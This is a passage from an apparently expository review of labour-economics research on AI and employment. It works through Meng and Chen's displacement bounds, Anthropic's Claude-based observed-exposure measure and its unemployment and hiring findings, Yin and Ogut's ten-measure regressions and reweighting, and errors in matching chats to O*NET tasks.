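The next step is to estimate how much time chatbots saved. Meng and Chen take encouragement to raise the fraction of workers using chatbots by 35 percentage points, and users to save 2.8 to 3.0 percent of their hours. The extra time saved is then 0.35 × 0.028 ≈ 0.0098 to 0.35 × 0.030 = 0.0105 of all hours, the work of about ten full-time employees in the same workplace. Dividing job losses by time saved gives

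0.0036 / 0.0105 ≈ 0.34 and 0.0036 / 0.0098 ≈ 0.36

Employers have therefore cut at most about 36 jobs for every 100 full-time jobs' worth of time saved. If encouragement raises use by only 30 percentage points, the limit is 40 to 43 jobs.

This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. The workers whom encouragement persuades to use chatbots must save as much time as other users, and the reported savings must be accurate. If users save half as much as they say, the limit doubles to about 70 jobs. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that only young workers lose jobs. If workers of all ages lost jobs at the same rate, young workers' share would not change and this bound would not capture the losses. That would leave only the 2 percent bound for total hours, which is too loose to rule out the roughly 1 percent fall in employment that would follow if all the saved time were turned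 into staff cuts.

Meng and Chen made a related calculation for the United States, using household survey data to compare more and less exposed occupations. They assume that

Δ log L_o = −q h_o

where L_o is now employment in occupation o and h_o is the fraction of its work hours in which people use AI. The coefficient q measures how much employment falls as AI use grows. Survey data imply that an hour of AI use saves about 0.35 hours of work, so q would be about 0.35 if employers turned all the saved time into staff cuts. This coefficient concerns hours of AI use, so it is not comparable with the Danish ratio, which concerns hours saved.

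One of the designs they re-estimated, by Bharat Chandar, compares the most and least exposed quarters of occupations through early 2025. Meng and Chen's figures imply that AI-assisted hours made up about 11 percentage points more of all work hours in the most exposed quarter. If employers had turned all the saved time into staff cuts, that quarter's relative employment would have fallen by about 0.35 × 11 ≈ 3.9 percent. The estimate is a gain of 0.6 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 4.9 percent to a gain of 6.3 percent, so it can't rule out full conversion. A second design, from the Budget Lab at Yale, has data through early 2026 and comes closer to ruling it out. Its upper limit for q is 0.39, just above the 0.36 that full conversion would imply over that period.

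Ordinary shifts in employment between occupations can be just as large. When Meng and Chen applied Chandar's design to 2015–2017, long before ChatGPT, relative employment in the most exposed quarter fell by 3.9 percent, although the interval included zero. So even if a loss as large as full conversion predicts had appeared, it would have been hard to attribute to AI.

The American calculation also assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Across 22 broad occupation groups, hours rose only about a quarter as much as this assumption implies, though the estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of detailed occupations, full conversion would lower relative employment in the most exposed quarter by less than 1 percent, far too little for these surveys to detect.

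## Anthropic's exposure measure built from Claude usage

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) score occupations on what people already do with Claude, whereas Meng and Chen had to infer AI use from exposure scores. Massenkoff and McCrory call their measure observed exposure and use it to compare unemployment and hiring in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release.

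### How the score is built

The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports and public datasets that began in early 2025. In the first release, Anthropic found that about 36 percent of occupations had some AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only about 4 percent had it in at least three-quarters.

Massenkoff and McCrory used data from August and November 2025 on conversations with Claude and requests that companies' own software sends to the model, both matched to O*NET tasks. They divided the count among tasks that had nearly the same meaning.

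A task then has to pass two tests. First, its capability rating from Eloundou and colleagues must be at least 0.5, so tasks rated 0 never count. Second, the task must appear at least 100 times in work-related use, or about 0.0025 percent of traffic. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give a formula for the coverage of task i, which in slightly different notation is

r_i = 1{U_i ≥ 100} × 1{c_i ≥ 0.5} × m_i

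U_i is the number of work-related uses and c_i is the capability rating. Each term in braces equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last factor, m_i, gives full weight to automated use, or delegation, and half weight to augmentative use, or assistance. If d_i is the automated fraction of a task's use, the simplest formula with these weights is

m_i = d_i + 0.5 × (1 − d_i)

which always lies between 0.5 and 1. The occupation's score is the average of r_i over its tasks, weighted by the time each task takes. Claude also estimates those times.

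Take an invented occupation, an events coordinator with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Capability rating | Work-related uses | Automated fraction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing announcements | 0.30 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Updating guest lists | 0.20 | 0.5 | 600 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Comparing venue contracts | 0.25 | 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Setting up rooms | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

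The coordinator's observed exposure is

0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.40

With the same time weights, the capability score would be 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.65. Comparing contracts adds nothing to observed exposure because it has fewer than 100 uses. If that count doubled to 120, the task's coverage would rise to 0.75 and the occupation's score to 0.59. If the use of Claude for announcements doubled to 10,000, the score wouldn't change. Observed exposure therefore measures how much of a job AI has reached, but reflects little of how heavily people use it there.

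The threshold matters because few tasks pass it. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6 percent of the tasks they could match have coverage above zero. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves judgment, but found that occupations rank in nearly the same order under many alternative choices.

### How much of each job Claude covers

By this measure, Claude covers 33 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 94 percent by the capability score. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Coverage for data entry keyers is 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, work in occupations with no coverage.

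Massenkoff and McCrory interpret the difference between 33 and 94 percent as a sign that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability. Legal rules, missing software and the need for human checks could hold back adoption. For example, a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen Claude used for it. But part of the difference comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every computer and mathematical task but automated only half of that use, coverage would be 75 percent. The two scores also differ in how they treat tasks that need additional software. Updating guest lists counts as 0.5 in the coordinator's capability score and as 0.95 in observed exposure.

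To validate the measure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For each additional 10 percentage points of coverage, projected growth is 0.6 points lower, so an occupation with 75 percent coverage would grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with none. The capability score alone has no such relationship with projected growth.

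This is weak support for the measure. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the government's past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends. If that is still true, the correlation suggests that the occupations in which people use Claude were already growing more slowly. Employment studies that used observed exposure would then have a problem with parallel trends.

### Unemployment and hiring

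Massenkoff and McCrory use unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and has not found one. Using the Current Population Survey, they compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who have no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no increase when they moved the cutoff for the exposed group anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile, or when they looked at government data on unemployment insurance claims.

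Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate relative to that of the unexposed group. It would easily detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent. But the exposed group is a quarter of the American labor force, or more than 40 million people, so some 400,000 additional unemployed workers could go undetected.

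Slower hiring would be particularly hard to see. In a stable labor market, the unemployment rate is approximately

s / (s + f)

where s is the fraction of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and f is the fraction of unemployed people who find one. If s is 1 percent and f is 32 percent, unemployment is 3.0 percent. If f then falls by 14 percent, to 27.5 percent, unemployment rises to only 3.5 percent, which is too small a change for this method to detect.

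The 14 percent in this example is the decline Massenkoff and McCrory found when they measured hiring of young workers directly. The survey interviews the same people in consecutive months, so they could count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job in each group of occupations. About 2 percent started jobs in unexposed occupations each month throughout the period. The monthly rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, with a gap visible from 2024. The average rate for these occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a decline that is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such decline.

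The result is consistent with the slower hiring in the payroll records, but it is also a before/after comparison with a single shift. 2022 is an awkward baseline because technology companies had only just stopped hiring heavily. Massenkoff and McCrory add that young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to school, and that surveys often record job changes inaccurately.

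Anthropic published the paper on March 5, 2026, and corrected the chart of this result on March 8 because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were reversed, according to TechInformed. The original chart would have shown hiring slowing in the occupations with no exposure.

### Later evidence

In July 2026, McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research, concluded that AI has had no significant impact on the American labor market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), says that McCrory had repeated the unemployment comparison with newer government data and found the same result. McCrory accepted that young people were having more trouble finding jobs exposed to AI, but pointed out that hiring had slowed across the economy since 2022. McCrory expected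 this assessment to hold for only about 12 months.

In contrast, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. The rise comes from workers taking longer to find new jobs, not from faster job loss. Kaymak ranks occupations by what AI is capable of, so the choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement is also smaller than it appears, because an increase of less than a percentage point would be compatible with both studies.

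Anthropic's interviews also suggest that companies are adjusting through hiring. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard about few layoffs but reduced hiring. Their report, *Working with AI*, has the same title as the Copilot study. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before. Neither study has a comparison group of companies that don't use AI.

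### The case for usage data

The best argument for usage data is that capability scores poorly predict which tasks people use AI for. Mouchel and colleagues took 1,863 tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible and checked whether the higher-rated ones were more likely to show Claude use. In a random pair of one used and one unused task, the used task had the higher rating about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

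Poor measurement of use makes displacement harder to detect. Suppose AI lowers employment by 4 percent in occupations that use it heavily and has no effect elsewhere. If only half of the occupations with high capability scores use it heavily, a study based on those scores would find an average decline of 2 percent. A study based on a usage measure that correctly identified the heavy-use occupations would find the full 4 percent. Halving the effect makes it as hard to detect as doubling the standard error would.

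Capability scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of how much weight to give tasks for which AI would need additional software. Using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, Mouchel and colleagues calculate that 5.5 million Americans work in occupations with scores above 0.5 if such tasks get no weight, and 74.1 million if they get full weight. No data can settle the choice, because nobody has built the software. Usage data at least show whether people have found a way to use AI for a task.

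Another advantage of usage data over capability scores is that they separate delegation from assistance, since people can use AI either way for the same task. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that a typical conversation producing a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat and office products. In Claude Code, its product for programming and other long tasks, the typical session has one human prompt. Delegation is closer to displacement, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on this distinction in the payroll study.

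Usage data are also frequent and detailed. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, and tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, 2026 as on an average day in May. Eloundou and colleagues, by contrast, rated tasks in 2023, assuming a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time. Their ratings still determine which tasks can count toward observed exposure. The excluded tasks, those rated 0, now make up only 3 percent of Claude use, but that share could grow as models improve.

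Survey answers provide some outside support for the measure. Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents' Claude usage to the respondents' own estimates of how much of their work AI could do on its own. These estimates were higher in occupations with more observed exposure, although they exceeded observed exposure in almost every occupation. All the respondents use Claude, so the survey can't show whether the measure works for people who don't.

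Recording adoption is useful, but it also weakens the measure for causal research because people and firms choose whether to adopt AI. Unlike the lagged employment shares in the China study, observed exposure uses data from almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when changes in employment could already have affected AI use. For example, employers who can't find enough clerks may give more clerical work to Claude, so a shortage of workers would raise measured exposure and hide displacement. Capability scores have less of this problem because they don't depend on what employers did.

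### What Copilot and ChatGPT data add

The Copilot score of Tomlinson and colleagues accounts for how often Copilot completed the task. Observed exposure does not adjust for success, so a task people often try and fail to do with Claude counts as much as one Claude does well. Anthropic does collect data on task success. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer, and that adjusting for success changes which jobs look most exposed.

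OpenAI's researchers could match ChatGPT messages to the sender's stated occupation, whereas Anthropic's task data can't reliably show who made a request. Anthropic's survey does record occupations, but only for people who chose to answer.

Claude data have an advantage for studying businesses because they include traffic from companies' own software. Most of this use is automated. Office and administrative tasks made up 13 percent of it in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. A company whose software uses Claude to process invoices may need fewer clerks even if none of its employees uses a chatbot.

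All these sources miss work done with other companies' products, so *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats usage data as a complement to capability measures instead of a replacement. Researchers can test how much results depend on the platform by replacing one company's usage shares with another's.

### What Anthropic decides

Anthropic chooses the classifier, the thresholds, the sampling dates and the level of detail in the data it releases. The sampling dates can matter greatly. Until 2026, each report used seven-day samples. The share of conversations in which people gave Claude a task and left it to finish rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Appel and colleagues concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly automation was growing, and suggested that new product features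 might explain the reversal.

The effect on observed exposure was probably small, because a fall of 7 percentage points in the automated share of a task's use lowers m_i by only 0.035. Researchers who use the automated share itself to divide occupations into groups would be more affected, and they can't choose a different week.

Product launches also complicate comparisons between reports. The November sample came just before Anthropic released a new model, and the sample for the next report, from February 5 to 12, 2026, coincided with another release, according to Anthropic (2026). In June, the company moved to daily sampling, added a classifier for what each conversation produces, and began releasing monthly figures. These changes are improvements, but differences between the March and June reports could reflect the new methods as well as new behavior. The reports also have no fixed publication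 schedule that outsiders can rely on. In mid-November 2026, the Index's page on Anthropic's website still listed June 26 as its last update.

Anthropic also has an interest in the findings, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Large effects on employment would suggest its product is powerful, but could lead to regulation and public opposition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. McCrory's findings so far do not support such a rapid change, so the economists can evidently publish results that fit poorly with Amodei's warnings. McCrory has also described efforts to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). Outside researchers still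 need access to the data, because a company can influence what people learn by deciding which questions to study and when to publish.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes the coverage of each task and the observed exposure of each occupation. Its data repository also contains usage files from the Index reports, and early releases such as Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) already included the split between automated and augmentative use for each task. The Current Population Survey is also public.

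With these files, an economist can repeat the comparison of unemployment rates, change the cutoff for the exposed group or examine other outcomes. They can also replace Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with estimates from worker surveys and recalculate every occupation's score. Mouchel and colleagues used the task file to calibrate their own exposure index and released versions with and without the Claude data so users could compare them.

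Outsiders can't check other choices behind the measure. The coverage file doesn't show whether a task with a score of zero had 99 uses or none, so they can't use it to test a lower threshold. They also can't read the conversations, for good privacy reasons, so they can't check whether Claude assigned the conversations to the right tasks or correctly distinguished work from personal use. Someone with the public survey data could have found the reversed labels in the March hiring chart, but a similar mistake in how Claude sorts conversations would be much harder for anyone outside Anthropic to find.

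## How the choice of platform changes the estimates

Observed exposure reflects who uses Claude as well as what AI can do. A score built from another company's conversations could rank occupations differently and lead to a different estimate of the effect on employment. Yin and Ogut tested this by running the same before/after regression with ten exposure measures.

### One regression with ten measures

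The outcome is whether a person has a job, measured in the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. The survey assigns people without a job to the last occupation they held in the past five years. A programmer who loses a job and doesn't find another therefore lowers programmers' employment rate, but one who takes a warehouse job counts as an employed warehouse worker. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation and drops out of the data, so the regression can't detect the slower hiring of beginners that appears in payroll records.

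Three of the ten measures are versions of Anthropic's observed exposure, which Yin and Ogut call the composite. Five are each occupation's share of Claude conversations, three from the consumer chatbot and two from the API, which companies use to connect their own software to Claude. The other two come from Microsoft's Copilot. The table shows the change in the employment rate after 2022, in percentage points, per standard deviation of exposure. Standard errors are in parentheses.

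| Exposure measure | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 (0.035) | −0.003 (0.038) |
| Observed exposure, February 2026 usage | −0.155 (0.031) | −0.001 (0.034) |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 (0.045) | −0.020 (0.042) |
| Claude consumer share, December 2024 | −0.116 (0.035) | −0.017 (0.035) |
| Claude consumer share, August 2025 | −0.163 (0.033) | −0.072 (0.037) |
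| Claude consumer share, February 2026 | −0.222 (0.042) | −0.162 (0.047) |
| Claude API share, August 2025 | −0.144 (0.035) | −0.062 (0.035) |
| Claude API share, February 2026 | −0.152 (0.033) | −0.061 (0.036) |
| Copilot score | −0.191 (0.042) | −0.161 (0.040) |
| Copilot score, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 (0.039) | −0.036 (0.041) |

With all years included, every estimate is negative, and the largest of the eight unreweighted estimates is 1.9 times the smallest. Yin and Ogut describe 1.9 as the range across all ten measures, but the factor in their appendix is 22.4 when the reweighted measures are included. All the effects are small, and the largest amounts to about one more person without a job for every 450 workers.

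The rows differ in more than the platform. Larger occupations tend to have higher raw conversation shares, but not higher observed exposure, which is an average over tasks. The samples also range from 8.6 to 12.3 million people. Matching occupation codes for observed exposure removes about a third of the full sample, and 47 percent of the people removed have a bachelor's degree, compared with 31 percent of those who remain. Some of the spread in the estimates is probably due to chance. A test narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that all ten employment effects are equal, though it did reject equality for wages and labor-force participation.

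The second column weakens a causal reading more than the 1.9-fold range does. Without 2020 and 2021, the estimate for published observed exposure falls to nearly zero, and only two of the ten estimates remain significant at the 5 percent level, probably because the pandemic hit less exposed workers harder. Suppose a standard deviation of exposure raised the employment rate by one percentage point in those two years and made no difference in any other year, including 2023 and 2024. The average for 2015 to 2022 would then be 0.25 points higher for workers one standard deviation more exposed. Even if AI had no effect, the regression would show a fall of 0.25 points, which is larger than any estimate in the table.

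Yin and Ogut write that the ratio between the largest and smallest estimates stays at 1.8 when they drop the pandemic years. This is hard to reconcile with their coefficients without those years, which range from −0.001 to −0.162.

### Consumer chats and business software

Yin and Ogut rebuilt observed exposure using only consumer chats or only API use of the same model, and the two versions gave estimates with opposite signs. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer chats but 52 percent of API use, so different occupations get high exposure scores depending on the channel.

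| Usage sample | Consumer, all years | API, all years | Consumer, without 2020–21 | API, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.015 (0.058) | 0.006 (0.050) | −0.042 (0.052) |
| November 2025 | −0.098 (0.047) | 0.041 (0.047) | 0.048 (0.048) | −0.047 (0.041) |
| February 2026 | −0.076 (0.043) | 0.055 (0.044) | 0.069 (0.044) | 0.025 (0.043) |

The evidence that the two channels have opposite effects is weak. When the regression includes every year, the consumer and API estimates have opposite signs in all three samples, but no API estimate is significant, and only the November consumer estimate is significant at the 5 percent level. Without the pandemic years, all three consumer estimates become positive and two of the API estimates become negative, so the disagreement reverses in two of the three samples. With raw conversation shares, as in the first table,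 both channels give negative estimates.

Yin and Ogut attribute the disagreement to the different user bases, since both channels use the same models and the same method of matching conversations to tasks. However, API use is also more automated, and if the API estimates reflected that difference, they should be the more negative of the two.

### How a noisy score changes the estimate

Yin and Ogut explain the instability as measurement error. Let E be an occupation's true exposure and Y its outcome, with

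Y = βE + ε

Nobody observes E, so the economist replaces it with a platform's score, P:

P = λE + v

λ is the amount by which the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit. If people in highly exposed occupations are especially common on the platform, the score exaggerates differences in exposure and λ is greater than 1. The term v is the part of the score that is unrelated to true exposure.

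The regression estimate is the covariance of Y and P divided by the variance of P. If ε is unrelated to the score, then

Cov(Y, P) = βλ Var(E)

Var(P) = λ² Var(E) + Var(v)

Dividing both by Var(v), and writing κ for Var(E) / Var(v), gives the value the estimate approaches as the number of occupations grows:

βλκ / (λ²κ + 1)

Suppose κ is 4, meaning the variance of true exposure is four times that of the noise. In the textbook case of λ = 1, the estimate is 4/5 of β, because noise in an explanatory variable biases its coefficient toward zero. At λ = 2 the estimate falls to 8/17 of β (about 0.47β), since a one-unit difference in the score now corresponds to about half a unit of true exposure. At λ = 0.5 the effects of the noise and the change of scale cancel, and the estimate is exactly β. A platform's user base can therefore change the estimate even if the effect of AI is the same.

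But the regressions above don't work quite like this, because Yin and Ogut first divided each score by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of scale. The estimate then approaches

ρβσ

where σ is the standard deviation of true exposure and ρ is the correlation between the score and true exposure. The product βσ is the effect of one standard deviation of true exposure, which is what the economist would like to know.

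| λ | Estimate per unit of the score | Estimate per standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00β | 0.71βσ |
| 1 | 0.80β | 0.89βσ |
| 2 | 0.47β | 0.97βσ |

Standardizing the scores reverses the order of the platforms. The platform that exaggerates differences in exposure now gives the best estimate, because the noise in its scores is small relative to those differences. Measurement error of this kind could still produce a 1.9-fold range in the estimates, but only if some scores are much more closely correlated with true exposure than others, for example with correlations of 0.95 and 0.50.

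This kind of noise can't reverse the sign of an estimate. As long as a score is positively correlated with true exposure, ρ is positive and the estimate has the same sign as β. The sign could reverse only if the noise were related to ε, the other causes of the outcome, and the derivation assumes it isn't. If consumer and API scores both rise with true exposure but really do have effects of opposite sign, at least one of them must contain something else that is related to employment. That would be a more serious problem than the one the formula describes, and collecting more conversations wouldn't solve it.

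### Reweighting usage to the workforce

Yin and Ogut propose a correction based on how common an occupation is on the platform. They define

ψ_o = (occupation o's share of conversations) / (its share of employment)

and divide each occupation's score by ψ_o. For computer and mathematical occupations, ψ is about 9.5 in consumer chats and 15 in API use. For food preparation workers it is 0.08 in consumer chats.

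Reweighting shrinks the estimate for observed exposure by 93 percent, from −0.139 to −0.010. The Copilot estimate shrinks by 42 percent, from −0.191 to −0.110, and remains significant. Yin and Ogut expected the Copilot estimate to change less because Copilot's scores are closer to the makeup of the workforce and so should need less correction. The pattern does not hold when the pandemic years are excluded. The Copilot estimate then shrinks by 78 percent, and the estimate for observed exposure is close to zero even before reweighting.

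The main difficulty is deciding what ψ measures. One study removes it as a bias, but the Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* calculates the same ratio from American chats with Claude in August 2025 and treats it as a measure of how intensively each occupation uses AI. Its ratio is 12.3 for writers and other media workers, 0.7 for lawyers and judges, and 0.2 for doctors, nurses and similar practitioners.

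Each interpretation is partly right. Some of the ratios plainly don't measure use by people in those jobs. Agricultural workers have a ratio of 2.8 and engineers only 0.6, perhaps because Claude's classifier assigns questions about plants and animals to farm work. But programmers surely do use AI more than cooks, and dividing by ψ removes that difference along with any distortion. Yin and Ogut found that workers in occupations with a higher ψ tend to report more AI use in a survey, with rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.39. They present this as support for the correction, but it also means the correction discards information about adoption.

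Dividing an occupation's raw share of conversations by ψ leaves only its share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. The result therefore contains no information about AI.

Dividing by ψ also doesn't suit observed exposure, because the measure's threshold of 100 uses keeps the score from being proportional to usage. If a programming task has 5,000 uses, dividing that count by 9.5 leaves about 530, so the task still passes the threshold and its coverage stays the same. Dividing the finished score by 9.5 would lower it by almost 90 percent. In an occupation with a ψ of 0.5, a task with 60 uses would rise to 120 and begin to count. A better correction would divide the usage counts by ψ before applying the threshold. The Copilot score has a similar problem, since it also uses a threshold.

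The reweighted ranking is also hard to accept as a measure of exposure. Its top three occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, while statistical assistants drop 340 places. Cashiers are numerous and rarely appear in conversations with Claude, so the division raises their score. The highest reweighted score is nearly 14 standard deviations above the average, compared with 5 for the published measure. A few large occupations could therefore determine the −0.010 estimate, and the finding that the effect vanishes may be weak evidence about AI's effects.

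### Do the two estimates bound the true effect?

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the ends of a range, −0.14 to −0.01 percentage points, that contains the true effect. They assume that selection in which occupations appear on the platform biases the estimate in the same direction as selection in which tasks people in those occupations use it for. They can't test this, because no representative survey records how much time workers spend on each O*NET task.

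The range may also miss the true effect, because measurement error should pull both ends toward zero. After standardizing, each estimate equals the true effect times ρ, the score's correlation with true exposure, which can't exceed 1. If the true effect is −0.20 and the two scores have correlations of 0.70 and 0.05, the estimates would be −0.14 and −0.01, a range that excludes the true effect. The range also leaves out sampling error. The 95 percent interval for the reweighted estimate alone runs from about −0.10 to 0.08.

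The same objections apply to their reanalysis of Anthropic's validation test. The original test found slower projected employment growth in occupations with more observed exposure. Reweighting reduces that association from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per decade for each standard deviation of exposure. The reanalysis usefully shows that the result depends heavily on the weights, but the smaller estimate isn't necessarily better.

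### Earlier trends and standard errors

Yin and Ogut contradict themselves on whether employment trends were parallel before ChatGPT. In the main analysis, they report that none of seven exposure measures shows a significant difference in trends from 2015 to 2021. In the robustness checks, they report that six do, and the appendix shows that the exception is reweighted observed exposure. Excluding 2020 and 2021 does not change this result.

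They suggest that the failures reflect changes in the platform's user base during the earlier period, such as those after the launch of Claude Code. This can't be right, because Claude Code appeared in 2025, after the employment data end, and each occupation's score is the same in every survey year. The simpler explanation is that occupations that now use a lot of AI were already on a different path.

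The standard errors are also too small, because Yin and Ogut cluster by state instead of occupation. When they clustered by 22 broad occupation groups, none of the nine estimates they tested was significant. With so few groups, that test may be too strict, and clustering by detailed occupation would be a natural compromise.

Yin and Ogut reply that they use the regression only to diagnose instability, which doesn't require parallel trends. This is a fair defense of their narrower claim that results depend on the exposure measure. Their clearest evidence for that claim doesn't require a regression. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations by Anthropic's measure with the top quarter by other measures. Of the occupations in at least one of the two groups, 19 to 28 percent were in both. If the groups are equally large, they share about 32 to 44 percent of their occupations, compared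 with the 25 percent expected for two quarters chosen at random.

The lowest overlap, 19 percent, is with Claude's consumer conversation shares. Those data come from the same company, so the formula that turns conversations into a score seems to matter at least as much as the platform.

### When employment affects usage

The measurement-error formula assumes that usage doesn't respond to employment. But Anthropic's first usage sample dates from December 2024, almost three years after unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in the records that Frank and colleagues studied. Employers therefore had time to change how they used AI in response to that rise.

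The direction of this bias depends on how AI usage responds when firms shrink or grow. A firm that has cut staff because of high interest rates may ask the remaining workers to do more with AI. Usage would then be highest where employment had already fallen, and the regression would exaggerate displacement. But a growing firm has more workers to start conversations and more money for subscriptions, so growth would raise usage and hide displacement.

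A small extension of the model shows how strong the second bias can be. Let Y be employment growth, and suppose the usage score is

U = E + φY

where φ measures how much growth raises usage. If β is −1, Var(E) is 1, Var(ε) is 4 and φ is 0.2, then U equals 0.8E + 0.2ε. The covariance between growth and the score is

−1 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0

The regression finds no effect, even though AI lowers employment and the score has a correlation of 0.89 with true exposure. If φ were 0.3, the estimate would be positive. If cuts instead raise usage and φ is −0.2, the estimate is −1.25, which overstates the effect by 25 percent. A high correlation with true exposure therefore does not guarantee a good estimate.

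When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with the share of workers who report using AI in a survey, the association with projected employment growth became positive. Each standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 1.67 percentage points more projected growth per decade. This suggests that workers have adopted AI most in occupations that already had good prospects. It doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because the growth figures are government forecasts.

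Later usage data also give estimates that are hard to interpret as effects of AI. With raw consumer shares, the estimated decline in employment nearly doubles between the December 2024 and February 2026 samples, but use of Claude in 2026 can't have affected employment in 2023. When Yin and Ogut instead put each sample into the formula for observed exposure, the estimate shrinks from −0.113 to −0.083. Between the two samples, 42 percent of occupations also moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. They attribute such changes to product launches that brought in new kinds of users.

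Displacement can also lower measured exposure. Suppose two occupations each have 100 workers, and every worker has ten chatbot conversations a week. If AI displaces 40 workers in one occupation, that occupation's weekly total falls from 1,000 to 600. It now looks less exposed than the occupation that lost no jobs, which biases the estimate toward zero or even makes it positive. Yin and Ogut similarly warn that platform data describe assistance to current users better than the replacement of workers. API data are less vulnerable to this bias because a company that replaces clerks with software built on Claude still generates requests that look like clerical work.

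### Chats matched to the wrong task

Usage scores can also be wrong because the platform assigns a conversation to the wrong kind of work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat data with a survey of workers. The survey asks for each worker's occupation, shows the ten most important work activities that O*NET lists for it, and asks which of them the worker does and which they regularly do with generative AI. Four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 covered about 14,000 workers.

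Bick and colleagues used the answers to calculate how AI use is distributed over 332 work activities. The correlation between this distribution and chat data is 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the platforms are similarly low, from 0.08 to 0.38. Rank correlations are higher, from 0.35 to 0.69, because most of the disagreement comes from a few activities with very large shares. The table shows the most common activity in each source and its percentage of all AI use there.

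| Work activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing written materials | 0.1 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 23.2 |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Editing makes up 15.1 percent of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Many other people edit as part of writing a report or a legal brief. O*NET describes their work by its purpose, whereas a classifier usually has only the text of a conversation and matches it to the most similar activity. For example, an economics professor who asks for help with data is doing what O*NET calls researching topics in an area of expertise. A classifier would probably label the conversation as data analysis,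 which O*NET does not list for economics professors, so the professor's use would count toward the exposure of other occupations.

Such mistakes systematically raise the scores of occupations whose O*NET tasks have generic descriptions, whereas random mistakes would pull the estimate toward zero, like the noise in the formula. If editors were losing jobs for other reasons, such as a decline in publishing, assigning them other people's conversations would exaggerate displacement. For most occupations, though, the bias is probably toward zero. Bick and colleagues warn that occupation scores based on chats are likely to be inaccurate, and cite the measures used by Massenkoff and McCrory and by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as examples.

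Even with perfect classification, the share of chats devoted to a task isn't the share of workers who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about task t as

C_t = ω_t a_t n_t

where ω_t is the task's share of all work, a_t is the fraction of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and n_t is the number of chats each use requires. Suppose 30 percent of workers use AI for each of two tasks. One task makes up 10 percent of work and needs two chats, and the other makes up 5 percent and needs eight. The second task then generates twice as many chats, even though adoption is the same and the task is half as common.

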